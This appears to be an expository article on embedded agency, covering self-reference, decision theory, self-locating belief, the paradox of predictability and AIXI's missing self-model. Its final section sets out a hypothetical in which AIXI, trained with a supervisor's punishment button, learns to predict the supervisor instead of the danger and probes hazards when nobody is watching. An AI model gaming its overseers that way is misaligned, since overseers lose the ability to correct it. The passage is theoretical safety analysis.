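# Reasoning about oneself as a physical part of the world

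## A reasoner inside the world it reasons about

An embedded agent is a reasoner that is part of the world it models and acts on, and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. People and computer programs running on physical machines are embedded agents. Most theories of rational belief and choice instead describe a reasoner outside its world, which receives information through one fixed channel and acts through another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a work on machines that learn alongside other learning machines, identifies this separation as the typical assumption of single-agent reinforcement learning, the theory of learning from reward. Writers on the subject call the outside reasoner dualistic, Cartesian or decoupled, and "separated agent" covers all three terms.

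Treating a reasoner as separate from the world often does no harm. An astronomer predicting an eclipse can leave herself out of the calculation because her prediction does not affect the moon. She has to include herself when she predicts her own next decision, when somebody else has already predicted it, or when the world contains a copy of her. Logicians, philosophers and game theorists came across such cases separately, mostly long before anyone used the term "embedded agent". Stephen Kleene proved the central theorem on self-referring programs in 1938, Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and John Perry and David Lewis wrote their papers on beliefs about who one is in 1979.

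### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws the contrast with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any button presses. His problem is to find the button presses that earn the highest score.

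Since Alexei does not appear in the game, he can treat himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom". He can assume that he has no parts that could fail or conflict with each other, and that nothing in the game can damage him or change how he thinks. He can plan as though he will be the same reasoner at the last level as at the first, without allowing for a later self with other aims or worse judgement. He also needs no self-model (the part of an agent's picture of the world that represents the agent), because the game responds only to the buttons he presses.

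Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, and none of this holds for her. Which action she takes is one more fact about that world. Only one action ever happens, too, which makes it hard to say what it means for that action to be better than the rest. Demski and Garrabrant list four complications for agents like Emmy:

- They have no well-defined input and output channels.
- They are smaller than their environment.
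- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- Their parts are similar to the parts of the environment.

The four are connected. Emmy can change herself because she has parts, and a world much larger than Emmy has room for copies of her, which make it unclear where her own output ends. People act well from inside the world every day. The survey does not deny this, but argues that the standard theories do not explain how they do it.

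### How a program can refer to itself

Computer programs can refer to themselves without containing an infinite series of nested copies. Reasoning about oneself seems to require such a series, because an agent's picture of itself would have to include that picture, which would include a smaller one, and so on.

The naive attempt does fail. To output a text Q, a programmer normally writes "print Q", and, as *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) points out, that program is longer than Q and so leaves out some of itself. Moving the missing word inside the quotation only lengthens the program again. A *quine*, a program that outputs exactly its own source code, gets round this by using one piece of text twice. The lecture notes *Recursion Theorem* show the trick in English, and a close variant goes:

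> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes the whole instruction, quotation marks included. The quoted half doesn't need to contain a quotation of itself, because the unquoted half produces the quotation by copying. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts that John von Neumann had used the same plan in the late 1940s for an imagined machine that builds copies of itself from loose parts. The machine carries a blueprint of every part of itself except the blueprint. It duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, follows one copy to build a new machine, and attaches the other copy to the new machine.

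Kleene's recursion theorem extends the trick from printing to any computation at all. A program with the structure of a quine can reconstruct its own source code and then, instead of printing it, go on to do something with it. To state this exactly, give every program a number, and write φₙ(y) for the output of program n on input y. In one of the forms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* records, the theorem is that for every computable f(x, y) there is a number n such that

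φₙ(y) = f(n, y)

for every input y (where f gives no output, neither does program n). Take f(x, y) = x + y, and the theorem supplies a program that adds its own number to whatever number it receives. Take f(x, y) = x, and it supplies a quine. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, needs only one line for the informal version: a program can have access to its own description. Two programs can refer to each other by the same means, so a logician can write down an agent and a world that each mention the other's code.

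### Why a complete self-model does not fit

Besides its source code, a running agent has a memory full of observations and half-finished calculations, and a complete self-model would have to include all of that. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent "can't fit inside its own head." They observe that the agent is part of the environment, so a fully detailed model of the environment has to contain a fully detailed model of the agent, and a model that detailed would take up all the room the agent has.

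Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits of memory and sets aside 100 of them for its self-model. The whole memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states and the self-model only 2¹⁰⁰, so on average each setting of the self-model has to stand for 2⁹⁰⁰ different states of the agent. Setting aside more bits helps only until none are left for thinking. A quine avoids this problem because one half of its text determines the other half, but a memory full of varied experience has no such redundancy.

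Time limits self-simulation, as space does. Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates its own run, but only for a bounded number of steps. Without the bound, the construction breaks down. A program that had to simulate itself to the end before answering would also have to simulate its own simulation, and so on without end, so it would never answer.

The same is true of the world around the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) offers one way to make "embedded" precise, which is to treat the environment as one large computation that simulates the agent, among other things. The agent's computation is then part of the world's. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* adds that an agent smaller than its world might still hold the right theory of it, because the true laws of physics and the initial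 conditions could be short enough to write down, though the agent could work out only a little of what follows from them. Doubt about the consequences of what one already believes is called *logical uncertainty*, and Alexei never has it.

### Learning by weighing hypotheses

The standard account of learning is Bayesian. A reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and a probability for each, and on seeing evidence e revises the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' law:

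P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

A hypothesis gains probability in proportion to how strongly it predicted what happened. For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads could be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The reasoner initially considers these three hypotheses equally likely, and the coin then lands heads twice.

| Chance of heads | At the start | After one head | After two heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
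| 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/14 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/14 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 9/14 |

If the coin's true bias is one of the three, further tosses will drive the reasoner's probability for that bias towards 1. This works under a condition called *realizability*, which holds when the true world is among the hypotheses to which the reasoner gives positive probability.

Suppose the coin is fair, but the middle hypothesis is no longer on the list. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 over 1/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. When heads are five ahead, the odds are 243 to 1, and the reasoner is more than 99 per cent sure of 3/4, which is false. Later, tails will be five ahead, and the reasoner will be just as sure of 1/4. The lead will keep changing for ever, so the reasoner's confidence will never settle. Demski and Garrabrant list this kind of endless oscillation among the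 things that can go wrong without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and mistaken conclusions about causes.

One guarantee still holds for the reasoner with two hypotheses, each starting at probability 1/2. The reasoner always assigns the observed run of tosses at least half the probability that either hypothesis assigned it, so it never predicts much worse than the better hypothesis. But both hypotheses are poor here, so the guarantee doesn't ensure accurate predictions.

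This failure is hard for an embedded agent to avoid. Bayes' law requires each hypothesis to assign a definite probability to every observation, and an agent smaller than its world cannot fully work out those probabilities for even one detailed hypothesis. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal learner, can consider every computable world only because it is uncomputable. In games, the corresponding condition is called a *grain of truth*, and it requires each player to give positive probability to what the others actually do. When players reason about each other, this assumption can be inconsistent, not just unrealistic.

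### Two ways to value an act

A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses this bad argument to show that the probability of an outcome has to depend on the act. Decision theorists disagree about what kind of dependence to use.

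*Evidential decision theory* uses ordinary conditional probability. With S ranging over the possible states of the world and U for utility, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · U(A & S)

An agent following it chooses the act that would be the best news. *Causal decision theory* replaces P(S | A) with the probability that S would obtain if the agent were to do A, which philosophers write P(A > S):

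EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) · U(A & S)

David Lewis gave a version that avoids conditionals. Let each K be a complete hypothesis about cause and effect in the agent's situation: which of the things that matter to the agent its present acts would influence, and in what way. Then

EU(A) = Σ P(K) · U(A & K)

and the probabilities of the Ks stay the same whichever act is under consideration. In ordinary cases the causal formulas agree with each other, and with the evidential one. For the student, all of them recommend studying if passing matters enough to her.

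The evidential and causal formulas favor different choices in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes. By the evidential formula, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The causal formula uses the same probability q that the million is there for both choices, because the contents are already settled. Taking only the closed box is then worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

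Critics of causal decision theory point out that people who take one box end up richer. Its defenders answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. Some add that it would be rational to develop a disposition beforehand to take one box, even though taking one box is still the wrong act when the time comes. This position is slightly awkward, since someone following the theory would prepare in advance to act against it.

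The evidential and causal formulas can be undefined or hard to apply when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. The evidential formula uses P(S | A), which equals P(S & A) / P(A) and so is undefined when P(A) is zero. An agent that can study its own workings may become certain that it will not do A, which makes P(A) zero. Löb's theorem, a result about proofs that refer to provability, creates further difficulties for agents that reason by proof. The causal formulas require separating what an act influences from what it does not, which is hard when an exact copy of the agent is deciding elsewhere.

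### Beliefs about which thing one is

The last tool is an example from *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979). Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, and eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper he was looking for.

Perry had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he formed a new belief, "I am making a mess", and he argues that no description can replace the "I". A belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain his stopping only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which brings the "I" back. A more detailed description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", does not work either. He might have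 forgotten that he had shaved, in which case the description would not fit him, but he would still have been right that he was making a mess. Perry called beliefs about who, where or when one is "locating beliefs"; the usual term is now "self-locating beliefs".

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes the idea to an extreme by imagining two gods who know every fact about the world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If this is possible, then someone can have a complete and true description of the world and still have something to learn. Lewis concludes that to believe something is, fundamentally, to ascribe a property to oneself. If the god on the tallest mountain found out which god he was, he would ascribe to himself the property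 of living there, but he would learn no new fact about the world.

Sceptics deny that these cases are special and class them with Gottlob Frege's older puzzle of how someone can believe something of the morning star but not of the evening star, when both are Venus. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintained that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he originally intended. Whichever side is right, an embedded agent that has assigned probabilities to complete descriptions of the world still faces the practical problem of working out which of the things described is itself. Alexei doesn't have this problem, because whatever appears on the screen appears to him.

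People usually work out who and where they are by looking around. Lewis discusses an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building without learning who or where he is. If his reading convinces him that exactly one person in the world is in his current perceptual situation, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five on floor six, then he can tell who and where he is. This method gives no answer when two people, or one person on two different days, are in the same perceptual situation.

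## Predicting a machine that defies predictions

Many forecasts affect what they predict, unlike an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse. A published election forecast, for example, can change who votes. The *paradox of predictability* is the extreme case, in which a machine receives a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite.

### The equation P = not-P

Take a deterministic universe, one in which the laws of nature and the state of everything at one time fix the state at every later time. One part of it is a predictor with perfect data and unlimited calculating power. Another part is a device that will output either 0 or 1 at time t₂. At an earlier time t₁, the predictor must print its prediction P, a 0 or a 1, on a slip of paper. The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, whose version of the case Takács (2024) sets out in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions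 of Free Will*, add two conditions. The device receives the slip before t₂, and its mechanism reverses whatever it receives. If A is the device's output, then

A = not-P

A correct prediction requires P = A, and putting the two together gives

P = not-P

which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

A machine that defies the predictions it is given is easy to build. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction "green", and green when given "red". A short deterministic computer program could do the same.

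The problem comes from how the output depends on the prediction. Let f(P) be the output that follows if the predictor prints P. A correct prediction is a *fixed point* of f, a value for which f(P) = P, so it stays correct even after its own effect on the world is included. With two possible outputs, f can take only four forms.

| How the device responds to the slip | Output if P = 0 | Output if P = 1 | Correct predictions |
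| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it and outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores it and outputs 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does what it predicts | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Does the opposite | 1 | 0 | none |

Eclipses are like the devices that ignore the slip. Only the device that does the opposite leaves the predictor with no correct answer. (If the device tossed a coin, a forecast of even odds would be correct, but this device is deterministic.)

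### What an outside observer can predict

The universe is still deterministic, so something definite happens. Suppose the predictor's program prints 0 by default if it finds no solution. Then it prints 0 at t₁, and the device outputs 1 at t₂. An observer outside the universe who knows its initial state and laws can work out both events and correctly predict 1. This prediction, P*, is not an event in the universe, so the device cannot react to it.

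The outside observer has three equations and three unknowns, P, A and P*. The initial state fixes P and A, and the observer sets P* equal to A. The predictor inside also has three equations, but only two unknowns. The initial state fixes P and A, and success also requires that P = A. Nothing guarantees that the laws make them equal.

The predictor can also infer that it will print 0 and that the device will output 1. But it cannot print the correct prediction, because printing 1 would make the device output 0, and more data would not change this.

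Rummens and Cuypers distinguish *external predictability*, which means that an observer outside the universe could predict everything in it, from *embedded predictability*, which means that some part of the universe could. Determinism guarantees only external predictability. Still, Ismael notes that the device's behaviour is easy to predict when someone else supplies the prediction it reacts to. A bystander inside the universe can get it right if she keeps her own forecast in a sealed envelope. The case shows that any predictor can face an event it cannot correctly announce, because the event depends on the announcement, though others inside the universe may still be able to predict that event.

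### From Popper to Lewis and Richardson

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor can fully predict its own future, even in classical physics. He gave physical reasons and a logical one, based on Kurt Gödel's proof that if a machine can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some arithmetical statements undecided. Takács also reports Popper's point that a predictor may have to predict itself in order to predict another system, because once that system has information about the predictor, its behaviour depends on what the predictor does.

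Donald MacKay, a brain scientist, came to the problem through a puzzle about vision. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) quotes his recollection of presenting it in about 1952 to the Ratio Club, a London discussion group that included Alan Turing. Even if you could inspect any part of your own brain, you still couldn't see some states of your visual system, because seeing them would change them. MacKay then applied the same reasoning to belief.

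MacKay (1959), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagines a scientist who writes down a description of your brain and shows it to you. If the description concerns your breathing, reading it may excite you and change your breathing, but the scientist can allow for that. Suppose that reading a forecast of r breaths a minute makes you breathe 12 + r/4 times a minute. A forecast of 12 is wrong, since you would then breathe 15 times, but a forecast of 16 is right. If your response varies continuously with the forecast and stays within a bounded range, at least one forecast is correct, because a continuous function from a closed interval to itself has a fixed point.

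MacKay thought the part of the brain that stores your beliefs was different because it has to change when you come to believe a description of it. A description of its present state therefore goes out of date if you believe it. The scientist may be right to accept the description while keeping it secret, but you would be wrong to. MacKay called such a description "logically indeterminate" for you.

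One reply is that the scientist could find a description that becomes accurate once you believe it. MacKay agreed that you would then be right to believe it, but said you would not be wrong to disbelieve it, because your disbelief would make it false. The description would therefore lack what he called an "unconditional claim" to your assent. Coghill objects that some predictions leave a person unable to disbelieve them. He says that if he were told he was about to order a full English breakfast without beans, he would believe it, and it would be true. If so, the fact that his disbelief would have made the prediction false does not enable him to make it false.

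In a 1965 paper, Michael Scriven imagined someone who is determined to falsify predictions and has the same information and calculating ability as the predictor. This person can calculate the prediction without being told it, and then do the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. David Lewis and J. S. Richardson replied in 1966 that his conclusion depends on speed, because each side has to calculate what the other will calculate, and they cannot both count on having enough time to finish.

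This is a good reply to Scriven, but it does not help a predictor that must announce its answer at a fixed time. In Takács's example, a superintelligent machine has to press a red or a blue button at 11:59 to predict which of two bulbs will light at noon. A simple circuit then has a full minute to reverse one signal and light the other bulb, which takes almost no calculation. The predictor would fail no matter how much computing power or speed it had before 11:59.

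Without the deadline, speed matters again. If both sides calculate at finite speeds, the faster one wins, but one can imagine a faster device for any predictor, so embedded predictability still fails. If both are infinitely fast, the answer switches between 0 and 1 without end. An infinitely fast predictor can beat a slower device by revising its answer until the device has no time left to react, but an answer settled that late is hardly a prediction.

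### Two explanations of the failure

According to Rummens and Cuypers, the paradox arises because predictions are physical events. Printing a 0 has effects like any other event, and some of them can reach the thing being predicted. In principle, every prediction affects what it predicts, since even the machinery that calculates Jupiter's orbit pulls slightly on Jupiter through gravity. Prediction usually works because such effects are small enough to ignore, but the device magnifies one of them until that effect determines the outcome.

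Ismael asks why anyone expected a perfect predictor. The idea comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all things at one moment could calculate the entire future. Ismael stresses the word "all". In Newton's physics, no list of past events determines what happens next by itself, because something not on the list could also exert a force. The list must also include the fact that nothing else exists, and Ismael argues that no part of the universe can establish that fact, however much it observes.

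Special relativity makes the gap easier to see. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can be affected only by what lies in its *past light cone*, the region from which light or something slower could have reached it. Suppose the prediction at 11:59 and the lighting of the bulb at noon happen in the same place. An event at 11:00 can affect the bulb if it is up to 60 light-minutes away, but it can affect the prediction only if it is up to 59 light-minutes away. The region between those distances is a shell about 18 million kilometres thick. Radiation emitted from the shell at 11:00 could reach the bulb by noon, but the predictor could have had no sign of it at 11:59. Choosing a time earlier than 11:00 does not remove the shell. Ismael adds that there is no objective sense in which events in the shell have "already happened" when the predictor presses its button, because observers in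 relative motion disagree about which came first.

This explains why determinism does not guarantee a perfect predictor inside the universe, but not why a predictor must be wrong about this particular device. People routinely predict the behavior of an ordinary lamp on a timer, even though they cannot fully observe its past light cone either. Ismael attributes the guaranteed failure to interference, since every route from the predictor's data to the bulb passes through the prediction itself. This is essentially Rummens and Cuypers' explanation.

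Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, finds both accounts incomplete. Dorst argues that the paradox depends on predictions being physical events, but that this does not explain why a perfect predictor and a working device cannot coexist. Against Ismael, Dorst imagines a predictor in a Newtonian universe that has learned every particular fact about some past moment and guesses that there are no others. The guess could be right. But if the predictor then calculates correctly and reveals its prediction to the device, the prediction will be false. Dorst asks what could have prevented the guess from being right.

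Dorst's own answer, which Ismael proposed earlier and then abandoned, is that the laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens. That includes the prediction and the device's response, so a predictor in this position cannot have the right laws. Dorst accepts that the answer works only if there are not yet any facts about the future, a view that is hard to reconcile with relativity.

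The state of the universe includes the predictor, which helps explain why a lucky guess of that state can still lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose the predictor guesses the whole state correctly and prints 0 by default. A correct calculation then yields "I will print 0 and the device will output 1". That conclusion is true, but the printed 0 is still wrong. If the predictor instead prints whatever output it calculates for the device, its calculation cannot both finish and be correct, because the device would output 1 if the result were 0, and 0 if the result were 1.

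Victor Gijsbers connects this with Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a device can run the predictor's own algorithm, it can do the opposite of whatever the algorithm predicts, even if the predictor is outside the universe. Takács accepts this and concludes that the paradox arises because self-prediction is impossible. The argument fits Scriven's version, in which the device calculates the prediction for itself. But when the predictor reveals its answer and has a default, nobody has to solve an undecidable problem, and everyone involved can know that the device will output 1.

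### Breuer's theorem

So far the predictor has had perfect data. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random, and it does not require anything that defies predictions. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* gives the main steps:

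1. Every state s of the whole system determines a state R(s) of the observer, which is what remains when one ignores everything else.
2. Whatever the observer learns by measuring the system has to show up in the observer's own state.
3. The whole system has more degrees of freedom than the observer, so there are two different states of the whole, s and s′, for which R(s) = R(s′).
4. The observer is in the same state in both cases, so it cannot tell s from s′.

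For example, suppose the observer is a memory made of two switches and the rest of the system is one lamp. The memory has four possible states and the whole system has eight. Each state of the memory is compatible with the lamp being either on or off.

The argument assumes that the observer is only part of the system, that all its information is in its own present state, and that the rest of the system can vary while the observer stays the same. If wiring forced one of the switches to match the lamp, only four of the eight states could occur, and the memory could distinguish them all. So the theorem allows an observer to know a great deal about its surroundings, as long as its state is reliably correlated with theirs. It also leaves open whether the observer could find out later what the state was. For quantum physics, Breuer derives the further limit that observers cannot measure certain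 correlations between themselves and an outside system.

Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion by an argument closer to P = not-P. The observer answers yes-or-no questions and can reverse its answers. Suppose it examines whether it is observing some property perfectly, and it is in a state for which it should answer "no". If it answers "no", it has observed itself correctly, so it should have answered "yes". Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. Another observer could check its accuracy, but would face the same problem about itself. Perfect observation requires a correct answer in every state, and Aerts accepts that real observers can still be right with high probability.

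### What follows for free will

Popper inferred from the limits on self-prediction that the universe is indeterministic, even if classical physics is true. The inference is valid if determinism means that a predictor inside the world could calculate every event in advance to any desired precision, a definition Takács defends. The inference fails on the more usual definition, which says that an earlier state and the laws of nature fix whatever happens. The predictor with a default is a counterexample, because the initial state fixes both the 0 on the slip and the 1 from the device. Popper's use of Gödel is also weak, because nothing forces a physical predictor to take up the mathematical question that defeats it. It might print an error message instead, and that event could be perfectly predictable.

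Takács argues that an act is free only if no predictor could calculate it in advance, but concedes that the paradox does little to explain what free will is. The requirement of unpredictability is doubtful. If a friend correctly predicts that you will help a neighbour repair a shed, you are no less free when you help. Unpredictability is also clearly not enough for freedom, since the circuit with the two bulbs falsifies every prediction it receives but has no free will.

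The paradox does support the more modest conclusion that deterministic laws allow a person to make it a policy to act against any prediction revealed to them, as Ismael (2016) argues in *The Paradox of Predictability*. Rummens and Cuypers call this freedom "take-it-or-leave-it control". Most people would use it selectively. They might go along with a harmless forecast but act against one they found was part of an attempt to manipulate them.

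Ismael also compares decisions with predictions that make themselves true. If someone asks an oracle which word it is about to display, any word it displays is correct, so it can choose the word whose effects it likes best. Ismael argues that deciding is similar, because you cannot be wrong about what you decide. To the extent that your decisions control your acts, they also give you information about the future.

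None of this refutes the view that determinism rules out free will. Peter van Inwagen argues, in a passage Dorst quotes, that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past, and that since neither of these is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the remote past also fix any act that defies a forecast, so the argument applies to that act as well.

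## AIXI, an ideal learner with no model of its own brain

Unlike the predictor in the last case, which knew the laws of its universe from the start, AIXI has to learn everything from experience, though it has unlimited time to calculate. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, as a formal account of how to act well in an unknown environment. AIXI can learn to predict any computable world it interacts with, but none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI itself.

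### Solomonoff's prior

AIXI's beliefs extend a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised around 1960. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, reading a program made of coin tosses. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), which is 1/1024 for a 10-bit program and about one in a million for a 20-bit one. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string of data x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

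M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. Short programs start with more weight than long ones, but every program has some. Learning then consists of striking out the programs that got something wrong and comparing the weights of the rest.

This works very well if a program generates the data. Suppose that program is 20 bits long. It always fits the data, so M(x) never falls below 2⁻²⁰, however much data arrives. The product of the probabilities that the learner gave to each bit in turn is therefore also at least 2⁻²⁰. For any probability p, the shortfall 1 − p is at most ln(1/p), so the shortfalls add up to at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14, even over an infinite sequence. A similar theorem covers data from a random process with computable probabilities.

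### How AIXI chooses

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) divides time into cycles. In cycle k the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. The agent tries to maximize its total reward up to some final cycle m.

A possible environment is a program q that reads actions and prints percepts. AIXI gives each one the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so the probability of a run of percepts, given a run of actions, is

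ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the sum runs over the programs q that respond to a₁…aₘ with e₁…eₘ. The double bar means that the actions are inputs, to which ξ gives no probability. In cycle k, with everything before k already settled, AIXI chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. It multiplies the total reward in each possible future by the weight of the programs that would produce that future. Each Σ sums over the percepts that might come next, and each max picks the best action given the percepts so far. The arg max at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

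For example, suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and can pull a left or a right lever, and only two programs fit its history. One is 10 bits long and outputs a reward of 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right. The other is 12 bits long and does the reverse. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right, and AIXI pulls left.

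Hutter shows that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. He also gives an example in which no learner can be sure of doing well. The first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. Nothing beforehand indicates which action leads where, and a learner that chooses wrongly cannot correct its mistake.

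### Where the agent is missing

Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two computers connected by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each computer also has working memory, on what he calls "mutually inaccessible work tapes". Events in the environment can therefore add a percept to the agent's record, but they cannot erase the record or change how the agent reasons about it. When Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in its environment, he means only that the two exchange signals.

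The formula separates them in the same way. Every program q takes the actions as input, and none determines what the actions will be. AIXI's later choices appear only as the max operators, which are the same whichever q is true. AIXI therefore plans as though, in every later cycle, it will remember its entire history and choose the best action available.

AIXI also cannot be one of its own hypotheses, because each environment it considers is an ordinary program and no program can compute AIXI. Calculating ξ exactly would require knowing which programs will ever print a given run of percepts, and no general method can distinguish a slow program from one that will never print anything more. One could run all the programs side by side and add each one's weight when it prints the right percepts. The total would only rise, but one would never know how much weight was still to come, so the action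 that looked best could keep changing. A world that contains AIXI is therefore not computable, and realizability fails there.

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, has the same gap. It searches through programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, and the search itself takes about t × 2ˡ steps per cycle. If l is 100, AIXItl takes about 10³⁰ times as many steps as the programs it searches are allowed, so it cannot be one of them.

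### The anvil

Suppose engineers build an approximation of AIXI, put its circuits in a box, and connect the box to a camera and a robot arm. After enough experience, it could predict that an anvil would crush the box and how the metal would buckle. But it could not represent that its later choices depend on the box.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger, writing as Rob B, presents this objection in a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. He draws on arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI.

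The gap is clearest with damage milder than an anvil would cause. Suppose pulling the right lever gives a reward of 1, pulling the left gives 0, and 100 cycles remain. A technician is about to install a faulty chip that will make the box choose left every time. If AIXI has no evidence about such chips, its formula is calculated as if it will make the best choice in each later cycle, and gives a value of about 100 for letting the technician go ahead, when the true value is 0.

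AIXI does consider some programs that come close to the truth. In one, the arm stops obeying the action signal once the chip is in. With enough evidence for that program, AIXI would avoid the chip. But the program attributes the change to the arm, when the chip actually changes how the box chooses actions. If the robot had a second arm, AIXI might expect to pull the right lever with it, which the box with the faulty chip would never choose to do.

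Total destruction is different, because AIXI can represent something like it. Some of the programs it considers print zero reward forever after the anvil falls. Others stop printing, and Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) note in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that Solomonoff's prior reserves some probability for the data ending. The dispute is over how much weight such programs would have.

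Rob B argues that AIXI would give very little weight to programs that predict a change when an anvil falls on it. A program that predicts no change fits the past equally well and needs one less rule. If the extra rule takes 20 bits, the program containing it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the simpler one. An AIXI that has only observed a laboratory would therefore probably predict that it will keep seeing the laboratory after the anvil falls. If it had observed grit on its camera lens, it might even predict a clearer view once the camera is smashed.

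This argument is weakened by the fact that a program may not need a separate rule about anvils. It could simulate the physics of the room and read its percepts from the state of certain wires, which would go blank once the simulated anvil crushed them. This fits Hutter's view, as roughly summarized by a reader of the dialogue who had discussed the problem with him. According to that summary, AIXI would learn about its hardware by watching itself act, much as people see their own hands when they write, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. Neither side has proved which programs would have the most weight in a realistic case. But even a program that simulates the room perfectly has to take AIXI's choices as input, so the problem of the faulty chip remains.

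### Training, partial damage and self-inspection

One remedy Xia proposes is training. A supervisor could press a button to lower AIXI's reward whenever it starts to lift an anvil or goes near a cliff. AIXI generalises extremely well, so after training on eight dangers, it should recognise a ninth, and it need not understand death to avoid it.

Rob B answers that AIXI would learn to predict the supervisor rather than the danger, so it would not fear a hazard it expected the supervisor to miss. It might also notice that punishment comes only when a hand is near the button, and try the cliff edge when nobody is near the button. Small punishments near the edge do not rule out a large reward at the bottom, and the value of finding out could justify a jump. Xia suggests punishments that grow steeply towards the edge, up to a very large limit. Rob B thinks fear of that punishment might then dominate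 AIXI's behavior. He adds that the plan relies on people tricking an extraordinarily good predictor into expecting a punishment that would never come.

Hutter had already acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2003. A robot that receives less reward when it malfunctions has a reason to maintain itself, but it may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good, before it has had time to learn about batteries. He concluded that a robot in the real world needs some built-in abilities, just as animals rely on reflexes, innate behaviour and, in some species, a protected childhood. These abilities might keep a robot working, but relying on them means giving up the idea that AIXI could learn everything it needs from experience.

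Learning from partial damage is a better proposal. Engineers could hold a magnet to one fuse, let AIXI observe that its right arm slows down, and repeat this with other parts until it has an accurate map of its hardware. But an agent cannot learn from tampering that makes it forget the tampering. Experience also always continues after partial damage, so partial damage cannot show AIXI what follows total damage. Rob B compares AIXI to people who accept that brain injuries impair thinking but expect the mind to survive unharmed when the whole brain is destroyed.

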